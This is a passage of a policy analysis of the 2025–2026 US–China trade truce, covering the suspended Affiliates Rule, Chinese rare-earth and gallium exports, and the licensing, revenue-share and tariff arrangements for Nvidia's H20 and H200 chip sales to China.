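Chinese officials are very unlikely to have drafted such an elaborate system in ten days. More likely, they already had the controls ready and timed the announcement in response to the American rule.

### What each side promised at Busan

Negotiators settled the terms in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi approved them in Busan on the 30th. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal is long and specific, while the Chinese ministry's statement is short and omits much of what the Americans announced as Chinese commitments.

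| Subject | American account (White House) | Chinese account (MOFCOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | Washington suspends it for one year from 10 November 2025 | The same |
| Controls of 9 October | China suspends them worldwide | China suspends them for one year and will "study and refine specific plans" |
| Earlier mineral controls | China issues general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, in effect removing controls imposed since 2023 | Not mentioned |
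| Tariffs | Washington cuts the fentanyl tariff by 10 points and keeps higher tariffs suspended; China suspends retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March | Broadly the same, with China making "corresponding adjustments" |
| Soybeans | China buys 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025 and 25 million a year in 2026–2028 | "Expanding agricultural product trade", with no figure |
| Probes of American chip companies | China ends them | Not mentioned, apart from a reference to individual company cases |
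| Nexperia | China lets exports from its Chinese plants resume | Not named |
| Port fees and shipping | Washington suspends its measures for one year; China removes its retaliatory measures and its sanctions on shipping companies | Both sides suspend their measures for one year |
| TikTok | Not mentioned | China will "properly resolve" the issues with the United States |

The accounts agree on the central exchange, in which the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year and China suspended its October controls for the same period. The Wire China (2025) concluded that the Chinese restrictions had forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls.

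They differ on the older mineral controls, which mattered more to factories because the October rules had never taken effect. In November the ministry suspended the 2024 ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States for a year, but it did not mention the 2023 licensing system, and exporters still had to apply for licenses. The April 2025 licensing requirement for rare earths also remained. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA a year later that China had suspended the restrictions aimed specifically at the United States without dismantling its control system, and that its ban on sales to the American military remained in effect.

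By December 2025 the ministry was issuing general licences, each covering a set volume of shipments to one customer over a year. Reports suggested that buyers with a purchasing record benefited while smaller producers saw no change. The licences fell short of the removal of controls that the White House had announced.

### What suspending the Affiliates Rule gave up

Suppose a Chinese server maker on the Entity List sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in Shenzhen under a new name, and the subsidiary orders American network equipment that most Chinese buyers can import without a licence. The seller checks the new name against the list, finds no match and ships. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, this sale is generally lawful because the subsidiary is a separate company that BIS has not listed. If the rule were in force, the subsidiary would face its parent's restrictions from the day it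 was founded, and the seller would have to find out who owns each of its foreign customers.

The rule adds up stakes, so two listed companies that own 30 and 20 percent of a firm together meet the threshold. It counts only ownership, not control. A listed company that holds 49 percent of a firm and controls its board does not trigger the rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

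Without such a rule, BIS has to find subsidiaries and list them by name, as it did with Huawei's affiliates in 2019, and that can take years. BIS put the Chinese server maker Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

Nobody seems to have a firm count of the companies the rule covers. The Chinese ministry spoke of "thousands" of Chinese companies, and Evenett, drawing on press reports, gave the same order of magnitude. BIS expected to receive only 245 fewer licence applications because of the one-year suspension, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). These figures can both be right, because many subsidiaries buy nothing from the United States that would need a licence, and others would not apply if they expected a refusal. The number of applications is therefore a poor measure of how much trade the rule would have stopped.

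The effect on AI is indirect because the most important goods were already controlled. Advanced Nvidia chips need a licence to go to any buyer in China, or to any buyer elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a new subsidiary of a listed firm could not freely import them with or without the Affiliates Rule. The rule would have reached less sensitive goods, such as ordinary processors, networking gear, test instruments, and spare parts and materials for chip factories. A listed foundry can keep buying some of these through an unlisted subsidiary, which helps it keep production lines running, but there is no sensible way to convert that help into H100-equivalents.

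The suspension also applied more widely than the bargain required. BIS suspended the whole rule, including for affiliates of listed organisations outside China, according to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

BIS gave up very little legally, because the suspension notice included text that would automatically restore the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2026 unless the government acted. On 5 November, BIS issued a rule extending the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS did not say whether it would change the Affiliates Rule before letting it take effect. Subsidiaries will keep the goods they bought during the suspension.

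### Nexperia, the Chinese probes and older chips

The best-known company covered by the Affiliates Rule was Nexperia, a Netherlands-based maker of cheap, simple semiconductors such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers buy by the billion. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the rule brought Nexperia under the same restrictions on 29 September 2025. The next day the Dutch government invoked a Cold War-era law to gain power over the company's decisions, citing serious failings in its management. On 4 October China barred exports from Nexperia's operations in China, which package most of its chips. Carmakers warned of stoppages within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America.

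According to the American account, China agreed at Busan to let the shipments resume. Beijing began exempting chips for civilian use in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, though the company's Dutch and Chinese units kept fighting over control. None of this affected AI computing power, because diodes are not used to train models. But a BIS rule meant to stop evasion by Chinese firms had caused a shortage in the car industry within weeks, and negotiators had to settle both in the same deal.

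China could more easily bargain away its investigations of American chip companies. In September 2025 its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law in connection with its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, and its commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping case on American analog chips, which process signals such as sound and temperature. In October the regulator began investigating Qualcomm over another acquisition. According to the White House, China promised at Busan to end its investigations of companies in the semiconductor supply chain. Like the American letters on design software, these cases were recent, so China could drop them without giving up anything it had held for long.

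Washington also postponed a tariff that appears in neither account of the Busan meeting. In December 2024 the Office of the US Trade Representative had begun a Section 301 investigation into China's older-generation chips, which are used in cars, appliances and weapons. A year later it concluded that China's industrial policy for these chips was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. It set the new tariff at zero for 18 months and said it would raise the rate in June 2027, announcing the new level at least 30 days ahead. An existing 50 percent duty on Chinese semiconductors remained in place. The older chips do not run AI models, so the delay affects Chinese chipmakers' income more than China's compute. SMIC and other foundries do use revenue from older chips to support their advanced work, so the delay may help that work, but any benefit would be small and slow to appear.

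### The truce through the 2026 summits

The mineral shortages had not been resolved when Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. On the eve of the summit, China's exports of heavy rare earths were still down by half, and prices outside China had multiplied, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026). Trump returned with a new Chinese pledge to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, in addition to soybeans.

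Xi's visit to Washington in late September led to an extension of the truce from 10 November to 10 January. Yeni Şafak's *US and China extend bilateral trade truce through Jan. 10* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China's performance had not been perfect and that Washington wanted to see whether it would improve over the coming months. The two-month extension put some pressure on Beijing but also kept the American concession in place.

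More than a month after the announcement, neither government had published a legal notice to put the extension into effect, according to Trivium China's *China’s Critical Minerals Off Switch Isn’t As Ironclad As Washington Thinks*. BIS acted days before the deadline. On 9 November, China extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, and later that month it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, when a new bilateral Board of Trade also held its first meeting.

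### Rare earths promised and shipped

American companies have been getting somewhat fewer magnets than they did before the dispute. From November 2025 to April 2026, China shipped 3.06 million kilograms of rare-earth magnets to the United States, which Evenett calculated was 9 percent below the average for the same months of the four previous years. China's magnet exports to the world were 25 percent above their average over the same period, and the European Union, Japan and South Korea each received more than in any of the four earlier periods. The United States was the only major destination to fall below its earlier range. In July, shipments to the United States in 2026 were running 20 percent below the 2022–2024 average, according to Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026). August shipments were 512 tonnes, 13 percent less than a year earlier, according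 to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

Shipments of the metals and their compounds fell much further. The think tank Silverado (2026) found that China sent the United States 56 tonnes between May 2025 and February 2026, compared with 792 tonnes in the same ten months a year earlier. About half of that period came before Busan, so the truce cannot explain the whole drop. But a year after Busan, American rare-earth imports were still nearly 75 percent below their level before the restrictions, according to a CSIS estimate in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026).

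Estimates of yttrium shipments from China to the United States vary with what analysts count. Evenett found none in the six months after Busan, whereas CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reported 20 tonnes in February 2026 alone. Evenett counted only the pure metal, not oxides or other compounds, which probably explains the difference. Even 20 tonnes is less than a third of the 66 tonnes that arrived in January 2025, and aerospace manufacturers were rationing yttrium.

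Low shipments do not prove that Beijing refused licences. Buyers may have ordered less or drawn on stocks, and trade in individual metals is so irregular that a month or even half a year with no shipments can be normal. Before the restrictions, the United States imported only trace amounts of dysprosium and terbium from China, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, so the absence of direct shipments since Busan is weak evidence of refusals. Low yttrium shipments are stronger evidence, because American buyers used to receive the metal regularly and were publicly known to be short of it.

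The case that China did not deliver is strongest for gallium. Chinese exports of the unprocessed metal to all countries fell by 94 percent in 2025 and had not recovered by May 2026, six months after China suspended its ban. In April the price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram, more than triple its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said it had received permits to supply customers in Asia and Europe but none for the United States.

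Hart and Funaiole offered four possible reasons: a backlog of applications, worry about military use, a wish to favour Chinese makers of gallium chips, and a desire to keep leverage over Washington. A backlog is a poor explanation for rare earths, since the European Union was getting record quantities of several metals while American supplies shrank. Evenett suspected a strategy of "divide and rule". A backlog or an industrial motive is more plausible for gallium, where exports collapsed everywhere. Jessica DiCarlo, a geographer at the University of Utah, cautioned on Trivium China's podcast that Beijing cannot start or stop shipments at will, because provinces, local officials and companies also shape what gets mined and shipped.

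The Busan bargain has the same flaw as Trump's 2019 promise on Huawei, when China made concessions in return for licences that American officials could delay. This time Washington has suspended a rule, which anyone can verify in the Federal Register, in return for rare-earth licences that Chinese officials can delay. Neither government's account set a minimum tonnage, so American negotiators can't easily show a clear breach.

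For AI, Washington's larger concession may be the controls it chose not to issue. CSIS argued that China's rare-earth restrictions have repeatedly kept the United States from using its own tools, including chip controls. The software letters, the reported freeze and the Affiliates Rule all support that view, but the restraint has limits. In November 2026, while the truce was still in effect, BIS restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips abroad.

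The leverage should weaken as other countries build mines, refineries and magnet plants. By CSIS's count, the Trump administration had committed more than $7.3 billion to such projects by spring 2026, including a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. American output covered only a third of the country's consumption of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, and new gallium plants will not reach full capacity until mid-2027 at the earliest. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would catch up on rare earths within ten months. That looks optimistic for the heavier ones, so chip policy will probably remain exposed to this pressure through 2027.

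### Farm purchases

China is on course to meet its Busan pledge to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in 2026. Its other farm purchases came to $7.2 billion between January and September, the lowest for that period since 2019, according to a Reuters analysis in Head Topics' *China US Agriculture Trade Deal Under Scrutiny*. At the Beijing summit, China pledged to buy $17 billion a year, prorated for 2026, but the White House has not said whether the pledge took effect in May or will do so once agreed tariff cuts take effect. *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026) reports that Beijing has said further purchases depend on those cuts. The cuts were still pending in mid-November.

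## The H20 chip: banned, released and refused

The American concessions of summer 2025 included one AI chip, Nvidia's H20. Washington stopped its sale to China in April, agreed in July to license it again, and had issued the first licences by the end of August. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold almost none under the new licences.

### A chip designed around a threshold

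Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after BIS tightened its limits in October 2023. The chip's TPP is about 2,370, just below the first threshold of 2,400. A second test covered chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if their performance density reached 3.2, and the H20's is about 2.9. Nvidia stayed under both thresholds by disabling most of the arithmetic capacity of the H100's processor while keeping its large silicon die, which lowers the performance density.

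Neither test measured memory, and the 2023 revision had dropped an earlier limit on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 more and faster memory than the H100, with the same links.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 2,370 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB per second | 4,000 GB per second |
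| Link to other chips | 900 GB per second | 900 GB per second |
| Licence needed for China | since 2022 | since April 2025 |

An H20 is about 15 percent as useful as an H100 for training, where processing speed is usually the limit, but it can be faster for inference. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read it from memory 57 times a second and the H100 only 48 times, so a single user gets faster answers from the H20. By a simple count that ignores the data each conversation needs, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck once roughly 37 people share the chip. An H100's processor is fast enough to serve nearly 300, but the 10 gigabytes left after loading the model could not hold that many conversations.

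This is why people described the same chip so differently. President Trump called it "obsolete" (Fortune, 2025), while former officials and policy specialists called it "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). Trump's description is fair for training large models but wrong for running them.

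Nvidia does not publish unit sales, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company sold about one million H20s in 2024. For 2025, HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* cites a forecast of 1.5 million chips worth $23 billion, or about $15,000 each. The article labels them H200s, but Washington had already barred that chip from China, so the forecast almost certainly concerned the H20. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April 2025 (Nvidia, 2025), which at $15,000 each comes to about 300,000 chips.

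A million H20s have the processing power of about 150,000 H100s, but more total memory bandwidth than a million H100s. Estimates of China's compute based only on processing power therefore understate how useful these chips could be to companies running AI models for users.

### The April licence requirement

On 9 April 2025, five days after China put rare earths under licensing, American officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send the H20 to China. On 14 April they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, it also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of them. BIS closed the gap left by its own formula by notifying the company directly, as it would with the chip-design software firms in May.

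The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A supercomputer runs one problem across thousands of processors, so the speed of the links between them matters as much as the speed of each chip. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the H20's fast connections had raised this concern. The requirement also applied to AMD's comparable chip, the MI308.

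Nvidia warned that it would take a charge of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for chips and components it had already made or ordered. The actual charge was $4.5 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the ban also cost Nvidia $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and that AMD put its own write-off at $800 million. Mobile World Live quoted the analyst Richard Windsor, who thought Nvidia was unlikely to find buyers elsewhere for such a slow chip. He was mostly right, although Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China that summer.

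### Was the July reversal part of the magnet deal?

Nvidia announced on 14 July that the administration had signalled it would grant licences for the H20 and that sales would soon resume. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that the decision was linked to the rare-earth magnet agreement, according to Newsio (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told senators in June that Washington was not trading chips for rare earths, but in July he said American negotiators had used the H20 in the Geneva and London talks.

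Lutnick and other officials also argued that Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20, according to a Bloomberg report that Shorouk News carried. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, replied that the chip was far better than what China could make and would substantially help its AI development. Some administration officials also privately opposed the sales.

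These explanations are hard to reconcile. If Chinese companies could match the H20 with domestic chips, China would not have supplied many magnets in exchange for it. The timing supports Lutnick's account, since the London deal came in June and the withdrawal of the software letters in early July. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump at the White House days before the announcement, and the company's lobbying may have mattered as much as the minerals. Neither government put the H20 in a published agreement. Most likely, officials had several reasons to release the chip and presented the release as a trade concession once they had decided on it.

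Chinese companies had been free to buy the H20 until April, so the concession gave China nothing new. Compared with a lasting ban, though, it let China buy perhaps a million more inference chips a year.

### The 15 percent share

Huang and Trump also agreed on 6 August that Nvidia would give the US government part of its revenue from H20 sales in China, according to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. AMD accepted the same terms for the MI308. Trump had asked for 20 percent and settled for 15. The Associated Press' *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025) reported that he confirmed the arrangement on 11 August. Bessent presented it as a model for other companies.

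The government never wrote the arrangement into a regulation. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not mention it, and the White House conceded in August that the legality was "still being ironed out", according to Tom's Hardware. In its report for the quarter to July, Nvidia referred only to an "expectation" among officials that the government would receive the money. The company warned that a request for the money could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay, Fortune reported.

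Nvidia had thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if geopolitical obstacles cleared. The Treasury's 15 percent share would have been $300 million to $750 million. Revenue under the licences was about $50 million by the end of that quarter, according to a summary of Nvidia's accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). That is about 3,000 chips at $15,000 each, and the Treasury's share would be $7.5 million.

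### The legal objection to paying for a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. A share of the revenue from the licensed sales looks like such a fee. It is hard to argue otherwise, because Trump said that if he released the chip, he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something".

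The government could answer that the companies paid voluntarily, since the licences did not require payment. Dong (2026) argued in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that courts should look at what a charge does, whatever its form. She added that a payment meant to raise general revenue is a tax, which only Congress can impose.

A separate problem is that the Constitution's Export Clause forbids taxes and duties on articles "exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied the clause broadly, striking down taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for exported cargo because they burdened the act of exporting. The Court allows a user fee that pays for a government service, but the fee has to match the service. A fee of 15 percent of sales bears no relation to the cost of reviewing an application.

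The best defence against the Export Clause is that the H20 may not count as an article "exported from any State", because TSMC makes it in Taiwan and Nvidia can ship it to China without it entering the United States. Some lower-court cases support that reading, but Dong noted that the Supreme Court has never settled the point. Clark Packard of the Cato Institute described another defence to Reason (2025), which is that the clause restricts Congress, while here the president was levying the charge. That defence looks weak because a president can tax only with authority from Congress, and Congress cannot delegate a power that the Constitution denies it. Packard thought the argument raised a more basic question about the separation of powers.

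No court appears to have ruled on the 15 percent share. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found no judicial decision interpreting the fee ban. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026 for company records about the payments, but they did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement.

The companies that would pay have little reason to sue, because they could lose their licences if they won. Dong suggested other plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, American buyers facing longer waits, and states that would collect less corporate tax. But Nvidia sold only $50 million of H20s, so it is hard to show that any of them lost much.

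Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, seems to have shared the doubts. He testified behind closed doors to members of Congress on 2 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* reported that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Teter had objected to the H20 payment. According to Meeks, Teter had warned that there was no lawful way simply to hand profits to the government, so the administration collected its later 25 percent charge on the H200 as an import tariff. This is one opponent's summary of private testimony, but it fits the switch to a tariff.

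Critics also objected on policy grounds. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said the payment signaled to China and American allies that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". A government that earns a share of each sale also has a reason to approve more sales, whatever the result of the security review.

### Beijing turns the chip down

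China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia on 31 July, about two weeks after the reversal, to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or switched off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such function. The concern had some basis, since members of Congress had proposed a law that would require exported AI chips to report their location.

In August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, according to press reports. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks on CNBC had offended senior leaders and hardened their position. By the end of the month Nvidia had reportedly told suppliers to stop work on the chip. The Financial Times also reported that in mid-September the Cyberspace Administration told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer Nvidia product made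 for China. On 15 September the market regulator issued a preliminary antitrust finding in which it accused Nvidia of discriminating against Chinese customers by selling them degraded products. American rules had required Nvidia to degrade them.

Chinese agencies conveyed most of this in meetings and private instructions, so there is little public record of it. The firmest evidence is Nvidia's (2026) statement to shareholders that Washington had granted H20 licences from August 2025, but that the Chinese government had restricted the sales and left the company with inventory it could not sell. Nvidia has an interest in blaming governments for lost revenue, but it still needed Beijing's approval, so it had no obvious reason to name Beijing unless the claim was true.

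The United States announced the reversal and issued licenses, but the Chinese government refused the concession. Chinese companies kept the H20s they had bought before April and gained almost none from the July reversal.

### Would sales have kept China dependent?

Officials and Nvidia argued that the release would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia chips using the company's programming platform, CUDA, and tend to stay because switching to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting code. If American companies sold China chips slightly better than its own, the argument went, Chinese developers would keep using CUDA and Huawei would lose the customers it needs to improve. The revenue would also pay for American research, and Washington could still cut off supply. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to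 the American technology stack", according to Rabello's *Lutnick* (2025). He said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

Huang has also claimed that "export restrictions spurred China's innovation". Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reported that he still argues that keeping foreigners dependent on American technology helps the United States stay ahead. He may be right, though the policy he recommends would also earn his company the most money.

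Opponents reply that Beijing promotes Chinese chips whatever America sells. Its national chip fund and its targets for domestic production predate every control on AI chips. IFP estimates that Chinese output of AI chips was at most 4 percent of American production in 2025, so Huawei could probably sell nearly everything it made. If so, extra H20s would add to China's compute without taking many orders from Huawei, although they could still slow the spread of Huawei's software.

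The two sides mainly disagree about whether Chinese companies or the state chooses the chips. Companies can keep buying a better and cheaper foreign product for years, while the state can accept worse performance now to build a domestic industry. The events of 2025 favour the opponents on this point. Chinese companies bought about $4.6 billion of H20s in the last quarter of unrestricted sales, and about $50 million under the licences. Demand cannot have fallen by 99 percent in a few months without official pressure.

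But Beijing's behaviour also supports part of the dependence argument. Regulators would not have needed to discourage purchases if companies had already preferred Huawei. In 2024 they let companies buy about a million H20s, although officials were reportedly urging companies that autumn to buy Chinese chips. American chips did attract Chinese developers, which is probably one reason the government intervened.

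Beijing probably changed its mind for two reasons. First, the April ban showed buyers that Washington could cut off the H20 without warning, which made depending on it look riskier. Second, the Financial Times reported in September that Chinese regulators had compared domestic processors with the Nvidia chips that American rules allowed and concluded that the domestic ones were as good. That conclusion overrated Huawei's reliability and software, but it gave officials grounds to refuse a downgraded chip.

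Holding out for a better chip was probably not Beijing's main motive for refusing the H20, though it may have played a part. Beijing also restricted most purchases of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

The episode does not show what steady sales would have achieved. By July, Chinese buyers had seen a ban, its reversal and a public remark about addiction to American technology, which gave them reason not to depend on American chips. It is unclear whether China would have moved to its own chips more slowly without the April ban. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank, raised the same question about the 2022 controls but did not claim to know the answer.

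Nvidia said in August 2026 that it could no longer make a competitive data-centre chip for wide sale in China that both governments would approve. It also said its exclusion had helped competitors build up their own developers and customers.

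## The H200 sale: terms, approvals and deliveries

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China. BIS had never licensed the H200 for China. It is much stronger than the H20, which Beijing had turned down that summer. Trump wrote that he had told President Xi, who "responded positively", and that the United States would receive 25 percent. The National's *US to sell H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025) called the meaning of that figure unclear. Other American chipmakers were also eligible, so AMD could apply to sell its comparable MI325X.

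### The link to the truce

The timing suggests a connection with the trade talks. Reuters reported in November that the Commerce Department was reviewing its ban on H200 sales, and The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* noted that the review came as relations warmed after the Busan meeting. Trump then discussed the sales with advisers for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025).

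Neither government's account of the Busan meeting mentions the H200, and Trump named nothing that China would do in return when he announced the sales. Two weeks after the announcement, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks asked the Commerce Department for the text of any U.S.-China agreement behind the sales, as Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reported. Neither government appears to have published one.

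The H20 release was more clearly linked to the trade talks than the H200 sale, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied it to rare-earth magnets the day after Nvidia announced it. For the H200, officials gave commercial and strategic reasons, and the only payment they named was a share of the sales revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied for the change for months. The decision looks most like a goodwill gesture that the truce made easier. Washington may have hoped for steadier mineral supplies, but it had no enforceable promise from China.

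After the Beijing summit of May 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", and called H200 imports a "sovereign decision" for China, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. Reuters reported that Washington had cleared H200 sales to several large Chinese companies shortly after the two presidents met, which The Next Web described as a partial commercial concession. But BIS had already approved nearly 880,000 chips by 11 May, before the summit, according to licence records that a House committee later published. The leaders' conversation therefore cannot explain most of the licensing, though officials could still have approved the chips to improve the mood beforehand.

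### What officials expected the sales to achieve

Trump said the sales would keep American companies ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips. Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, described the decision as an attempt to find a middle ground that would keep American technology the world standard. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that H200 sales could slow China's drive for chip independence while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained unavailable to China.

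The case for the sale reportedly rested partly on Huawei's progress. If Huawei could already make comparable chips, withholding the H200 would cost Nvidia sales and deny China little. John Moolenaar, who had also criticised the H20 release, disputed the premise in a letter to Lutnick. He wrote that Huawei's gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally, using shell companies to buy from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories alone. According to the Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he concluded that the setback proved the existing controls were working.

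Moolenaar also wrote that total computing power matters more than the efficiency of any one chip. By that measure, H200 imports would help China even if Huawei's design were as good, because the imports, like those of the H20, would mostly add to Huawei's output rather than replace it.

The policy also depended on China's government letting its companies buy H200s freely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concluded that the sales would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but did not appear to be changing Beijing's push for domestic chips. Beijing could approve imports selectively or require buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well.

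### The January 2026 rule

BIS put the offer into force on 15 January 2026, when it began to review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. To qualify for this review, an exporter must certify that it meets a list of conditions. An application without the certifications is subject to the presumption of denial.

The first conditions protect American buyers by requiring the exporter to show that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Nvidia could easily meet them for H200s already in stock. They are harder to meet for new production, because H200s and newer chips compete for much of the same memory and packaging capacity. Nvidia nevertheless told Chinese clients in December that it planned to add H200 capacity and would take orders for it from the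 second quarter of 2026.

For each chip model, exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the maker shipped to customers in the United States for use there between the chip's commercial launch and the date of the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures both amounts in TPP, which for a single model is equivalent to counting chips. If Nvidia had shipped 1.5 million H200s to American customers since 2024, it could send up to 750,000 to China and Macau, even if it no longer sold any in the United States. Nvidia's past American sales therefore gave it room to export, while AMD's limit depended on its American sales of the MI325X.

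The remaining conditions concern the buyer:

- The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, to weapons programmes or to companies on the Entity List, and none of these may use the chips remotely.
- The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and how it physically protects the chips.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.
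- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass the weights (learned parameters) of models trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

Nvidia has to obtain most of this information from the Chinese buyer. BIS promised routine checks, but the Institute for Security and Technology judged the requirements difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. For example, a cloud company's customer list could be accurate in March and out of date by June.

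The independent laboratory that tests samples in the United States checks only that the chips are no faster than the exporter said, and does not check who uses them afterwards.

### How Washington collects the 25 percent

The BIS rule does not require a payment, although Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* lists one among its conditions. The government collects the payment through a 25 percent Section 232 duty on certain advanced chips, which took effect the same day as the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duty uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule.

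Because the new policy covers only exports from the United States, Nvidia has to bring H200s there from Taiwan, and pay the duty on them, before it can send them to China. Chips for American data centres are exempt, so the duty falls largely on chips that are passing through.

This route avoids the ban on export taxes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. It is legally stronger than the 15 percent share of H20 revenue because a statute lets the president impose tariffs on national-security grounds. But the chips enter the country only because the export rule requires it, so a court that judged the charge by its effect, as Dong urged for the H20, might still see a tax on exports.

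### The licence records

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the committee publish licence information when withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. According to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December and May. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about 26 percent, on 21 applications.

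Combining those totals with Business Today's figures for individual buyers gives the following picture.

| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | 8% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| All others (by subtraction) | about 2.25 million | about 608,000 | 27% |
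| Total | 3.4 million | 879,868 | 26% |

Alibaba accounts for about a third of the chips that companies sought and BIS had not approved. BIS may have refused these requests or may still have been considering some of them in May. The release caused an outcry in Washington because the Pentagon now lists all four named buyers as Chinese military companies.

Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called fake and accused of smuggling chips. Reporters from The New York Times found empty offices at both addresses. It is unclear whether BIS approved any sales through them, but their appearance in the applications shows how much the system relies on exporters to check whom they deal with.

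### From licences to deliveries

In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese clients that it hoped to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock before the Lunar New Year in mid-February, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In May 2026 Reuters found that about ten Chinese companies had American clearance but none had yet received a chip. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India.

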